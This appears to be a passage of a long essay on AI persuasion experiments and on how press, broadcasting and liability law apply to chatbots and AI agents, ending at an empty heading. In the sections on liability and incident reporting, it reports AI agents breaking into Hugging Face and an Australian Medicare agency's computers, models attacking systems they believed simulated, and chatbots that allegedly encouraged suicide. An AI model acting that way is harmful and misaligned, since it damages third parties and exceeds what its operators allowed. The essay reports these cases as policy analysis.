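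People often assume that a chatbot's greatest advantage over a broadcast is that it can tailor its message to each person. The evidence for this is mixed. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, had 820 people debate either each other or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it raised the odds that the opponent would agree more afterwards by 81.7 percent, compared with a human debater. That doesn't mean it persuaded 81.7 percent of people. If a human debater has an even chance of success, the odds go from 1 to 1.817, and the chance of success becomes

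1.817 / (1 + 1.817) ≈ 64 percent.

Without personal information, the chance would be about 55 percent, and the difference from human debaters was not statistically significant.

In a study with nearly a hundred times as many people, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that personalisation added only 0.4 points on average, and never more than one point with any method they tried. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Personal data therefore probably helps a little, but it does not explain why chatbots are persuasive. Their ability to answer objections probably matters more, although the two studies disagree on this too.

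### Against debaters and canvassers

A chatbot resembles a canvasser, so it makes sense to test them against each other. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In three of the experiments, participants discussed a British policy by text with either an AI model or a human, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best human persuaders could win £1,000.

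| Persuader | Shift compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary volunteers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | About 13 points |

The debaters still lost after the coaching, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

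The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it was faster. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Across all the persuaders, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion very well, whether or not the claims were true. When more of a partner's claims were false, participants were hardly more likely to suspect the partner of making things up.

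The experiment slowed the humans down a little by not letting them paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. They were also talking to strangers. A canvasser who could paste in answers, or a doctor messaging a patient who trusts her, might do better.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking with a canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity.

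Most of these effects had worn off five to ten months later, when 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the same policies again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants from the donation experiment took the same follow-up survey about four and a half months after their conversations, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The earlier British study found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

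### Why 0.5 can be larger than 13

It would be easy to put DellaVigna and Kaplan's 0.4 to 0.7 points next to the chatbots' 13 and conclude that chatbots are about twenty times as persuasive as television. But the two figures measure different things:

| | Fox News study | British chatbot experiments |
|---|---|---|
| People measured | Everyone who voted in a town, including those who never watched | Paid volunteers who had the conversation |
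| How they came to the message | Viewers chose the channel | Researchers assigned them a partner |
| Length of exposure | Up to four years | About 10 to 15 minutes |
| Outcome | Votes in an election | Ratings given right after the chat |
| Compared with | Towns without Fox News, but with other news | No persuasive conversation |

An average shift of 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100 could come from everyone moving from 20 to 23 and still voting as before, so it doesn't mean that 3 people in 100 changed sides.

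Suppose, though, that a 3-point shift did produce three extra votes for every 100 people who talked to a chatbot. One voter in six would still have to talk to it to match a 0.5-point rise across a whole town. A weakly persuasive broadcast can therefore have a larger total effect than a more persuasive chatbot if many people choose to watch the broadcast for years and few use the chatbot.

The figures also come from different audiences. Fox News viewers were more likely than other people to be Republicans already, so fewer of them were left to persuade, whereas a researcher can assign a chatbot to people who disagree with the position it argues for. In an election, if both parties used equally good chatbots, their effects might partly cancel out, as those of rival advertisements do.

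Chen and colleagues made a fairer comparison in 2025 by testing both kinds of message in the same experiments, with 10,417 Americans. Some participants watched a video, in some cases a real campaign advertisement, and others chatted with a version of Anthropic's Claude. The chatbot was no more persuasive than the videos, either immediately or, in the experiment that included a follow-up, five weeks later.

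Newer models do better. In the 2026 experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, with 19,145 participants, chatbots increased support for lower college fees by 20 points, and a campaign advertisement increased it by 13.5. However, the advertisement lasted at most a minute, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words. The participants also had to watch the advertisement, whereas people at home don't have to.

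### The price of a persuaded voter

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried to include the cost of getting people's attention. They estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with a campaign advertisement. They counted people as persuaded if they supported a policy about a month later and otherwise would not have.

For the advertisement, they started with a price of $50 for a thousand showings on YouTube, or 5 cents each. In their experiment, a video had raised support by about 5 points a month later. They assumed that at home, where people pay less attention, it would have 1 percent of this effect, or one persuaded voter in 2,000 viewers. The cost is therefore

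$0.05 × 2,000 = $100.

For the chatbot, they bought advertisements on Facebook's parent company, Meta, that invited people to chat, and paid $3.68 for each person who typed at least one statement. They assumed that the chatbot would have its full experimental effect, one persuaded voter in 20, which gives

$3.68 × 20 ≈ $74.

Offering people a dollar to chat brought this down to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, brought it down to $48.

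The result depends heavily on the assumption that an advertisement keeps 1 percent of its experimental effect in real life. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts Chen and colleagues asked, and the median was 14 percent. At 14 percent, an advertisement persuades one viewer in about 143 and costs roughly $7 per persuaded voter, a tenth of what the chatbot advertised on Meta costs. It is also generous to assume that the chatbot keeps its full effect, since a person who types one sentence and leaves hasn't had the conversation that participants had in the experiment.

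Newer models would reduce the chatbot's cost, but not by enough to close that gap. If a conversation persuaded 50% more people, the cost would fall from $74 to about $49. Chen and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and call their calculation a bounding exercise. It is more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for deciding which method is cheaper.

Finding enough people to talk to is also a problem. When the researchers offered a dollar, fewer than one in a hundred of the people who saw the advertisement typed at least two statements (73 of 8,253). YouTube estimated that a month of advertisements would reach 42 million people.

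### Attention, and people who already talk to chatbots

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Chatbot experiments mostly measure acceptance, because the researchers pay people to receive the message. Sceptics think receiving it is the harder step outside the laboratory. A message that convinces 1 percent of 10 million people persuades 100,000, ten times as many as one that convinces 10 percent of 100,000 people.

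Both British studies raise the same doubt. The conversations that persuade best are long and full of facts, and few people choose to spend fifteen minutes in one about housing policy. People didn't have to seek out an argument to hear one on Fox News or RTLM, because both stations offered a whole day's programming.

But chatbots may be acquiring the same kind of audience. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to them every week, sometimes about politics. The owner of a popular chatbot wouldn't need to advertise a debate, because users would raise the subject themselves while asking about everyday matters such as rent. In 2025, Chen and colleagues expected chatbots to become more persuasive as users came to trust them and feel something like friendship for them, but added that maintaining such long-term contact would be expensive. For a company that charges for the conversations, customers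 would cover that cost.

People who treat AI as a companion are the most likely to have long-term contact with it. If they tend to be lonelier than others, that alone doesn't show that the companion made them lonely. Lonely people may be more likely to seek one out, or something else, such as moving to a new city, may lead to both loneliness and companion use. Their loneliness also wouldn't show that the companion had changed their political opinions.

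Whether repeated conversations add up is still unknown. Suppose a monthly chat adds 10 points each time, and 40 percent of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. The shift right after each chat would be 10 points, then 14, then 15.6, and it would level off at

10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points.

In that case regular contact would sustain the effect without increasing it forever. But a second conversation may add less than the first because the user has already heard the arguments, or more because the user has come to trust the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

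Persuasion by chatbot would also be harder for outsiders to detect than persuasion by radio. Researchers could study tapes of RTLM, and an international tribunal convicted its founders. But most transcripts from the 2026 British experiments are closed to outsiders, because they contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model. If a company adjusted its chatbot's answers to favor or oppose a tax, critics would have only scattered screenshots as evidence.

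Rwanda is the best evidence here for the alarm argument, but RTLM broadcast publicly for a government that was already organising the killing. The chatbot experiments are better evidence for worrying about small, private shifts in opinion, which would matter most if many people relied on the same few chatbots.

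## Deciding which press and broadcasting rules carry over

If a few companies' chatbots can shift opinions in private, people will want rules for those companies. Under the regulation argument, they could copy the rule for the press, which needs no licence, or the rule for radio, which does. Either rule is a good guide to AI only if the reason for it also applies to AI.

### Why England stopped licensing books

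Free countries left the press free only in its later history. English printers needed official approval for most of the 150 years before 1695. Under the Licensing Act of 1662, judges approved law books, secretaries of state approved histories, and bishops approved most of the rest. The Act was meant to stop heresy and sedition. It also limited the number of master printers, which benefited printers who already had presses.

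Parliament let the Licensing Act lapse in 1695. The reasons the House of Commons gave were mostly about trade. The Stationers' Company could extort money from publishers, officials could search people's houses, and customs officers held imported books until the pages went mouldy. The Victorian historian Thomas Macaulay noticed that the Commons had not said whether unlicensed printing was good or bad for society.

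Other writers opposed censorship on principle. John Milton argued in 1644 that a censor would suppress truths along with errors. In the 1760s the jurist William Blackstone defined a free press as one that faces no restraint before publication, though the law may punish it afterward for what it prints.

These reasons carry over to AI unevenly. The complaint about monopoly carries over rather well, since OpenAI could afford an expensive licence more easily than a university laboratory could. Milton's argument applies fully to a rule about what a chatbot may tell people about their government, but hardly to a test of whether a model can break into computers, because an official can run that test without looking at the model's political answers. Blackstone's version relies on punishment after the fact, which works only if somebody notices the harm and can bear it. OpenAI took almost eight weeks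 to notice its agent's break-in at Medicare.

### Scarce frequencies

American broadcasting law grew out of interference between stations in the 1920s. In *NBC v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld federal rules on how networks dealt with their local stations. It reasoned that radio, unlike other means of expression, is not available to everyone who wants to use it.

The Court went further in *Red Lion* (1969). A radio preacher had attacked the journalist Fred Cook on a small Pennsylvania station, and federal rules entitled Cook to free time to reply. The station objected that the government was interfering with its speech. The Court upheld the rules because many more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies. It put the rights of listeners above those of the station.

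In 1972 a Florida newspaper attacked Pat Tornillo, a union leader who was running for the state legislature. A state law entitled him to a free reply in its pages. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law, although a right of reply was still lawful on the radio. Tornillo's lawyers had pointed out that few people could afford to start a rival newspaper, but the Court didn't think this justified telling editors what to print.

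AI is on the newspaper's side of this line because one company's chatbot doesn't interfere with another's. Advanced chips are scarce and expensive, but so were printing plants in 1974, when the Court rejected that kind of scarcity as a reason to regulate the press. In 1997 it also refused to treat the internet like broadcasting, partly because space online isn't scarce.

American courts also gave reasons other than scarcity for regulating broadcasting. In 1978 the Supreme Court let the government penalise a station for an afternoon broadcast full of swearing, because radio comes into the home and children can easily hear it. That reason has some force for chatbots that teenagers use alone in their bedrooms, but it supports protections for children rather than a licence for every developer.

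### Who pays for a printed mistake

After 1695, English printers could publish without prior approval, but they could be taken to court afterwards. People whose reputations were damaged by a false statement could sue its author, editor and publisher for libel. A newsagent who had no reason to know what was in the paper was usually not liable, so liability fell mainly on people who could have checked the content.

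Many newspaper articles were unsigned, so governments wanted a named person to hold responsible. Germany's press law of 1874 required every periodical to name a responsible editor. Some papers gave the title to a *Sitzredakteur*, or "sitting editor", whose real job was to serve the prison sentences while other people made the editorial decisions. A law that requires a human supervisor for each AI system could likewise create supervisors who take the punishment for other people's decisions, unless they have the power to stop the system.

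Publishers aren't always liable for errors in what they publish, either. Two Americans relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* when picking mushrooms to eat, and both needed liver transplants. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's facts. The judges worried that such a duty would discourage publishing. They distinguished the book from aviation charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much as they use a compass.

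A chatbot's answer about the contaminated well consists of words, like the encyclopaedia, but the resident consults it about one glass of water, much as a pilot consults a chart. The publisher in *Winter* hadn't written the book, whereas the developer's own system composes the chatbot's answer, and the resident has no separate author to sue. The fear of discouraging useful information carries over, since a company facing unlimited claims might refuse all medical questions, including the ones it answers well.

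### Other people's posts

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act came out of two lawsuits. In 1991 a court treated the online service CompuServe like a newsagent because it didn't screen what people posted. In 1995 another court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher because it did screen posts. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by leaving offensive posts up. Congress removed that incentive in February 1996. Under the law's key sentence, which Reason quotes, nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A person who libels a neighbour on Facebook can still be held liable, but Facebook can't.

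Neither half of this reasoning applies to text that a chatbot composes. Someone harmed by a chatbot's invention can sue only the company, because there is no separate author to sue as there is with a Facebook post. Developers also don't need immunity as an incentive to filter harmful answers, since filtering saves them money if they are liable for those answers. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, agrees that the law doesn't cover a chatbot's own words.

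The best argument for immunity is that a chatbot only remixes what other people wrote. A reply published in the Daily Journal argues that this defense should fail when the chatbot made up the false claim. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh adds that human writers also rearrange words they have seen before, and that doesn't excuse them from libel.

On 24 March 2026, a federal judge in California ruled on two lawsuits over fraudulent Facebook advertisements for Chinese penny stocks. The cases differed mainly in what the victims said Meta's software had done. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, they complained that it had shown the advertisements to more people, and Section 230 barred their claim. In *Bouck v. Meta*, they complained that Meta's AI tool had written some of the text and generated some of the images. The judge let that claim continue, reasoning that the scammers supplied the idea but the language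 was "still the creation of Meta".

The judge had to assume for the moment that the victims' account was true, and they later lost anyway. He dismissed the case in June because federal securities law bars such claims under state law, as Goldman (2026) explains in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. The victims had got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta made the false statements, and that same argument brought their claims under securities law.

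Meta had also said that software, not a person, reviewed the advertisements. This did not persuade the judge, because Meta had chosen to use software. In effect, he applied the old rule about editors to a company that had replaced its editors with software.

### Publisher, carrier, speaker or manufacturer?

One company can have several of these roles at once, and the best comparison depends on what went wrong:

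| Role | Familiar example | Usual American rule | Where it fits AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | A telephone company | Doesn't pay for what callers say | An email service that delivers an agent's message |
| Host | Facebook | Doesn't pay for users' posts | A web page that a chatbot quotes unchanged |
| Publisher | A newspaper | Pays for libel if it was at fault | A false accusation that a chatbot composes |
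| Speaker | A columnist | May express any opinion, but pays for libel | A view that the company tells its chatbot to promote |
| Manufacturer | A car maker | Pays for injuries from defects | A missing age check or warning |

Courts have tested the developer's role as publisher most directly. In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it made up an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. Walters sued for libel, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), the judge found that the chatbot's warnings would stop any reasonable person from taking its output as fact, and that OpenAI hadn't been careless because it had worked hard to reduce invented answers.

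The first finding is hard to reconcile with older libel law, under which a newspaper couldn't protect itself by printing "this paper may contain errors" under its title. The finding is also awkward for OpenAI, which hopes people will rely on ChatGPT. The second finding departs from the usual test of fault in libel, which is what somebody knew or should have known about one sentence. Nobody at OpenAI had seen the sentence in this case, so the judge considered the care that went into the whole system, as a court might do for a car maker.

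OpenAI won without relying on Section 230. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that a company that can win on easier grounds does not want to risk a ruling that removes its other defences. Libel law for AI therefore develops slowly. Another test may come from Minnesota, where a company is suing Google for more than $100 million over a false statement in an AI-written search summary. Quinn Emanuel reports that a federal court sent that case back to the state courts in January 2026.

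A German court has been stricter. In 2026 it held Google responsible for errors in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Marcus, in *Maybe Section 230 doesn't shield AI companies from liability, after all*, reads the ruling as treating the summaries as Google's own speech, and passes on a reader's suggestion that American law may already do the same. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) also favours making companies answer for their chatbots, but estimates that the ruling could be devastating for the feature. Tests found mistakes in about 10 percent of the summaries, and people make more than 5 trillion searches a year, so

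5,000,000,000,000 × 0.10 / 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 16,000 mistakes a second.

This overestimates the number of summaries by assuming that every search produces one, and most of the mistakes won't libel or injure anyone. But the figure shows why rules written for editors fit badly. A newspaper can avoid most libel by having somebody read each article before publication, which Google can't do for its summaries. Google could still show fewer of them, for example none about named private individuals.

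### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most closely watched American case treated a chatbot as a product. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, had long conversations with a chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character on an app made by Character Technologies. He died by suicide in 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. The defendants asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case under the First Amendment, which protects speech. They compared the chatbot with video games and other media that courts already protect.

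In May 2025 Conway let most of the case go ahead. Her objection to the comparison could serve as a general rule for analogies. She wrote, as quoted by Courthouse News, that her decision depended on "how" the chatbot resembled protected media, not on whether it did. The defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, so she was "not prepared to hold" that they are "at this stage", which left room for a better explanation.

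She also ruled that the app was a product, but only for claims about defects in the app, such as a missing age check, not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this distinction nonsensical because nobody can describe what is wrong with such an app without describing what it says to people. That argument holds for a chatbot that flatters a lonely teenager, but it applies less well to an age check, which works the same way whatever the conversation is about. Goldman thinks the First Amendment also stops governments from requiring age checks, however.

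Goldman also has a more practical worry. Conway let Garcia argue that Google had supplied a component of a defective product. If that makes every supplier of a language model liable for every app built on it, suppliers may stop letting other companies build on their models, and the industry would end up with even fewer firms. A rule that limited competition in this way would have benefited the Stationers' Company in printing. *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* (Bhardwaj, 2026) argues instead that the makers should be held responsible for the growing harm their chatbots do.

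No higher court has ruled on these questions. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. Settlements compensate families but give later judges little guidance. A widow has since sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI replied that it could not have known the gunman's plans. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that by October 2026 the two sides in this case were also arguing about the First Amendment.

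### Do listeners have a right to hear a machine?

Character Technologies argued that its users have a right to receive what the chatbot writes, and Conway allowed it to raise that right on their behalf. Goldman thinks the company avoided claiming to be the speaker so that it could still deny being the publisher if somebody later sued for libel.

The best precedent for listeners' rights is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). The US Post Office was holding back Communist propaganda from abroad, including the *Peking Review*, until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The publishers in Beijing had no rights under the American constitution, but the Supreme Court struck the rule down because Americans had a right to receive the magazine without asking an official. The same reasoning may protect people's right to receive what a chatbot writes, even though the chatbot has no rights of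 its own.

Refusing all protection would also have alarming consequences. A state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor or explain its abortion law, and users would have no constitutional argument against it. Such mistakes can last a long time. In 1915 the Supreme Court held that films were a business and not part of the press, and state boards cut and banned films during the 37 years before it reversed that position. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) asked Conway to let a higher court review her order early, partly because first rulings on a new medium have such lasting effects.

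Garcia's side answered *Lamont* by arguing that somebody in Beijing wrote the *Peking Review* and meant it, whereas nobody meant the chatbot's sentences, so its users may have no one to listen to. *When Chatbots Talk*, by midwesterncitizen, recounts that her lawyers also cited *Miles v. City Council of Augusta*, a 1983 case about a Georgia couple who collected money from passers-by who wanted to hear their cat, Blackie, say "I love you". The couple objected to buying a business licence, and the court remarked that a cat is not a person with a right to free speech. But the case was about the cat and its owners, and nobody had forbidden the people of Augusta to listen.

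In a 2024 case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt, asking whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it leaves an AI to decide which posts are hateful. Conway relied on that passage in a ruling that both Goldman and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticise. Goldman points out that a single justice's musings are not law. To Goldman, strings of words are obviously speech, and the proper question is whose speech they are.

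The case for protecting AI output is strong against censorship but much weaker as a defence to claims about careless design, and much of the disagreement disappears once the two are separated. In *Lamont*, the government wanted to keep people from reading something. Chatbot users have the same interest in being able to read a text, whoever or whatever composed it. But a parent who sues over a missing age check isn't trying to keep an idea from anyone. Listeners' rights also don't always favour the company, since the court in *Red Lion* used them to justify regulating a broadcaster.

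Companies may also be unable to claim every protection at once. In August 2026 another federal judge refused to block a California law that limits addictive feeds for children. He thought a feed that shows users more of what they already like is not the platform's own speech, whereas in *Tornillo* editors had chosen what to print. Meta and the other platforms have appealed. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) infers from the ruling that such a feed should at least keep its Section 230 protection, since it only passes on what users post. A feature that composes new text could lose both protections, because it does more than pass on users' posts and no editor chooses what it says.

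### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued the company in June. The eight states rely on consumer protection law, which forbids unfair and deceptive business practices. Most of their allegations fall into three groups.

Some allegations concern what ChatGPT wrote, such as dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide or violence. OpenAI can answer these with the free speech arguments from *Garcia*. Other allegations are that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and seemingly compassionate so that people would trust it and keep using it. These raise the same dispute about whether a chatbot is a product. The rest concern what OpenAI told the public about its safety testing. They are the least novel and may be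 the easiest for the states to win. People at the company made those statements, so a judge could rule on them without settling who composes a chatbot's answers, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising.

OpenAI says it has built in protections for children, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) also reports the company's claim that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. The states are worried about the few who spend hours on it, and an average gives little information about them. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers. The states doubt that the new version is safer, and no court has yet ruled on any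 of their claims.

Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states want limits on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values, in addition to penalties and damages. Such an order would work much like a licence, except that a judge would issue it and it would bind only one company. OpenAI objects to being the only company bound and wants policies for the whole industry. Its objection has some merit, since a competitor could continue the research that the order restricted.

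### Damage without a message

Freedom of the press is as irrelevant when an AI agent breaks into a computer as it is when a newspaper's delivery van knocks down a shopkeeper. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they weren't telling the public anything, so there was no libel to correct, no listener with a right to hear and no third party's post to host.

The obvious law to apply is the federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes "whoever" intentionally gets into a computer without permission. In August 2026 a federal appeals court considered how that word applies to AI agents. Perplexity offers an assistant that shops on Amazon through its users' accounts. Amazon objected, and in March a judge ordered Perplexity to stop, but the appeals court lifted the order. It reasoned that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the user had entered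 Amazon's computers (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

This makes sense when somebody asks an agent to buy toilet paper, but it leaves a gap when an agent does something nobody asked for. The agent can't break the hacking law because it isn't a person. OpenAI counts as a person under that law, but nobody at OpenAI decided to break into Hugging Face. Techdirt reports that lawyers generally think a prosecution is unlikely for this reason. It contrasts the case with that of Robert Morris, who was convicted after he wrote and released a program that disabled a good part of the internet in 1988. Anthropic's models have also broken into other companies' systems, after researchers wrongly told them that everything around them was simulated.

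Negligence law fills some of the gap because it doesn't require intent. The appeals court expressly left open whether Perplexity could escape such claims. Hugging Face couldn't inspect OpenAI's agent beforehand, so it is in the position of the woman who drank the ginger beer, not the workman who knew his crane was defective. Who should pay is less clear when a customer runs the agent. Courts do sometimes hold the toolmaker responsible. In a comment on McCarthy's post, Goldman recalls that Ticketmaster won a case in 2007 against a company whose software helped ticket brokers grab seats for Hannah Montana concerts. It is unclear which rule applies to the doctor who receives an invoice for a radio slot that an agent bought.

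Attorneys general have also turned to laws on conduct. In August, 15 of them wrote to OpenAI about Hugging Face, where the agent had taken more than 17,000 hostile actions. They told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop tests in which its models attack computers until it could control those tests (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Their letter mentions consumer protection and privacy law but doesn't discuss speech. Alabama then opened an investigation under its deceptive trade practices law (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

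Deceptive-trade laws are a slightly odd fit for a break-in, but the attorneys general are using the laws they have. Those laws mostly apply after the damage is done.

### Reports and audits

Three states have passed laws that apply earlier. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans, protects employees who report dangers, and gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It allows only 72 hours for such reports and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has gone furthest, with a law that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

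None of these laws depends on whether a model's output is speech. They resemble the rules for aircraft accidents more than anything in the history of printing. There was no need to require printers to report a pamphlet, because its opponents could buy a copy.

The Medicare break-in shows how much such deadlines could help. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency 83 days after the break-in, although its security team had recorded the incident by day 54. A 72-hour deadline starting on day 54 would have cut the delay to 57 days, and a 15-day deadline would have cut it to 69. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI didn't know about the break-in. An auditor could help shorten that period by checking whether a company reads its agents' records, so the Illinois law is a useful addition to the other two.

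The deadlines might not have helped. California counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured, so this break-in would probably not have qualified. The reports also go to state officials, who would have had to pass the warning on to Canberra. Lawmakers could fix both problems by counting unauthorised access to other people's computers as an incident and requiring companies to tell the victim.

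### How long do such rules take?

Farrell and colleagues point out that people inside and outside publishing worked for a long time to establish editing, peer review and libel law, and had to keep revising these institutions. The same was true of deposit insurance for banks. Society's adaptation to print therefore doesn't show that it will adapt to AI without similar work.

The institutions around printing often took a long time to develop. William Caxton set up England's first press in 1476, and press licensing didn't end there until 1695. The Royal Society began publishing a scientific journal in 1665 but didn't routinely ask referees for written reports until the 1830s. If AI needs institutions like these and they take as long to develop, they will arrive far too late to deal with the models of 2026.

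But those intervals don't measure how long a rule takes to make. English governments kept licensing for two centuries because they liked it. Congress passed the Radio Act about seven years after regular broadcasting began, and many broadcasters wanted it because interference was ruining their business. It passed Section 230 less than a year after the Prodigy ruling. California's law came into force a little over three years after the release of ChatGPT. Legislators can act quickly when the problem is easy to describe and powerful companies want it solved.

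It takes longer to learn whether a rule works. Walters sued in 2023 over a model's answer, and OpenAI had replaced that model several times by the time he lost. Garcia's case lasted 15 months and ended without setting a precedent. Illinois can require audits from 2028, but auditors will need an agreed standard for a well-controlled agent, and accountants took decades to develop their own standards. Incident reporting is probably the quickest of these systems to build, and judges and auditors depend on it because they can't learn from failures that are kept secret.

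The radio version of the regulation argument fails because AI systems don't interfere with one another as stations do. The press version supports only the narrower conclusion that chatbots shouldn't need official approval for what they say. Neither history shows whether a developer should need permission to release an agent that can break into computers, because no press or transmitter could do that.

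## Choosing a comparison and stating its limits

Anyone who needs a rule for AI agents that break into computers will need a comparison other than the press or radio. Many are available, but the choice may have little effect on what people think. Psychologists have studied how comparisons affect opinion mostly by using descriptions of crime.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison and asked what the city should do. Everyone saw the same statistics, but half the students read that crime was a wild beast preying on Addison, and the other half read that crime was a virus infecting the city. Of those who read about a beast, 74 percent mainly suggested enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences. Of those who read about a virus, 56 percent did, and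 the rest preferred reforms such as better schools. Only 3 percent of the students thought the metaphor had influenced them.

In a second experiment, the two reports differed by a single word, and the gap was about as large, 71 percent against 54. The gap disappeared when people instead thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that contained neither word. The metaphor affected what people chose to investigate next when it was in the report's opening sentence, but not when it was in the last.

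In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) ran four follow-up experiments on whether describing crime as a beast or a virus changes which measures readers prefer, and found no effect. They added a version that called crime a "problem" to see which of the two metaphors influenced readers. In their largest experiment, with 1,026 participants, 52 percent of the beast readers and 58 percent of the virus readers who saw the original wording put an enforcement measure first, the reverse of the expected pattern.

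Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the meaning of one of the five answers had changed. In their earlier work, people had rated neighbourhood watch programmes as closer to enforcement, but by 2014 people rated them as closer to reform. When that answer was counted as reform, people who read the beast metaphor were about 5 points more likely to choose enforcement, both in the data from Steen and colleagues and in a new experiment. The reclassification is defensible, but the result isn't strong, because its direction depends on how one answer is classified.

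They also ran a cleaner test with only two answers, more patrols or better schools. Patrols won 61.0 percent of the beast readers and 53.4 percent of the virus readers. If each group had about 260 people, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.61 × 0.39 / 260 + 0.534 × 0.466 / 260) ≈ 0.043,

so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −1 to 16 percentage points. (They report a significant result from a different test, which asked whether more than half of all answers matched the metaphor.) In the same experiment, Republicans and Democrats differed by 22 points. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky had described the effect of a metaphor as larger than the gap between the parties.

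A German replication with 115 people is just as ambiguous. In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) found the effect only after excluding the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally.

A metaphor can probably shift opinions about crime a little, though by much less than a reader's politics does. But Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) call framing powerful in their review of the research, though they add that people can always reframe an issue for themselves. Opinions about AI may be easier to move because fewer people have settled ones, but testing that would require separate experiments.

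### Thieves, tools and assistants

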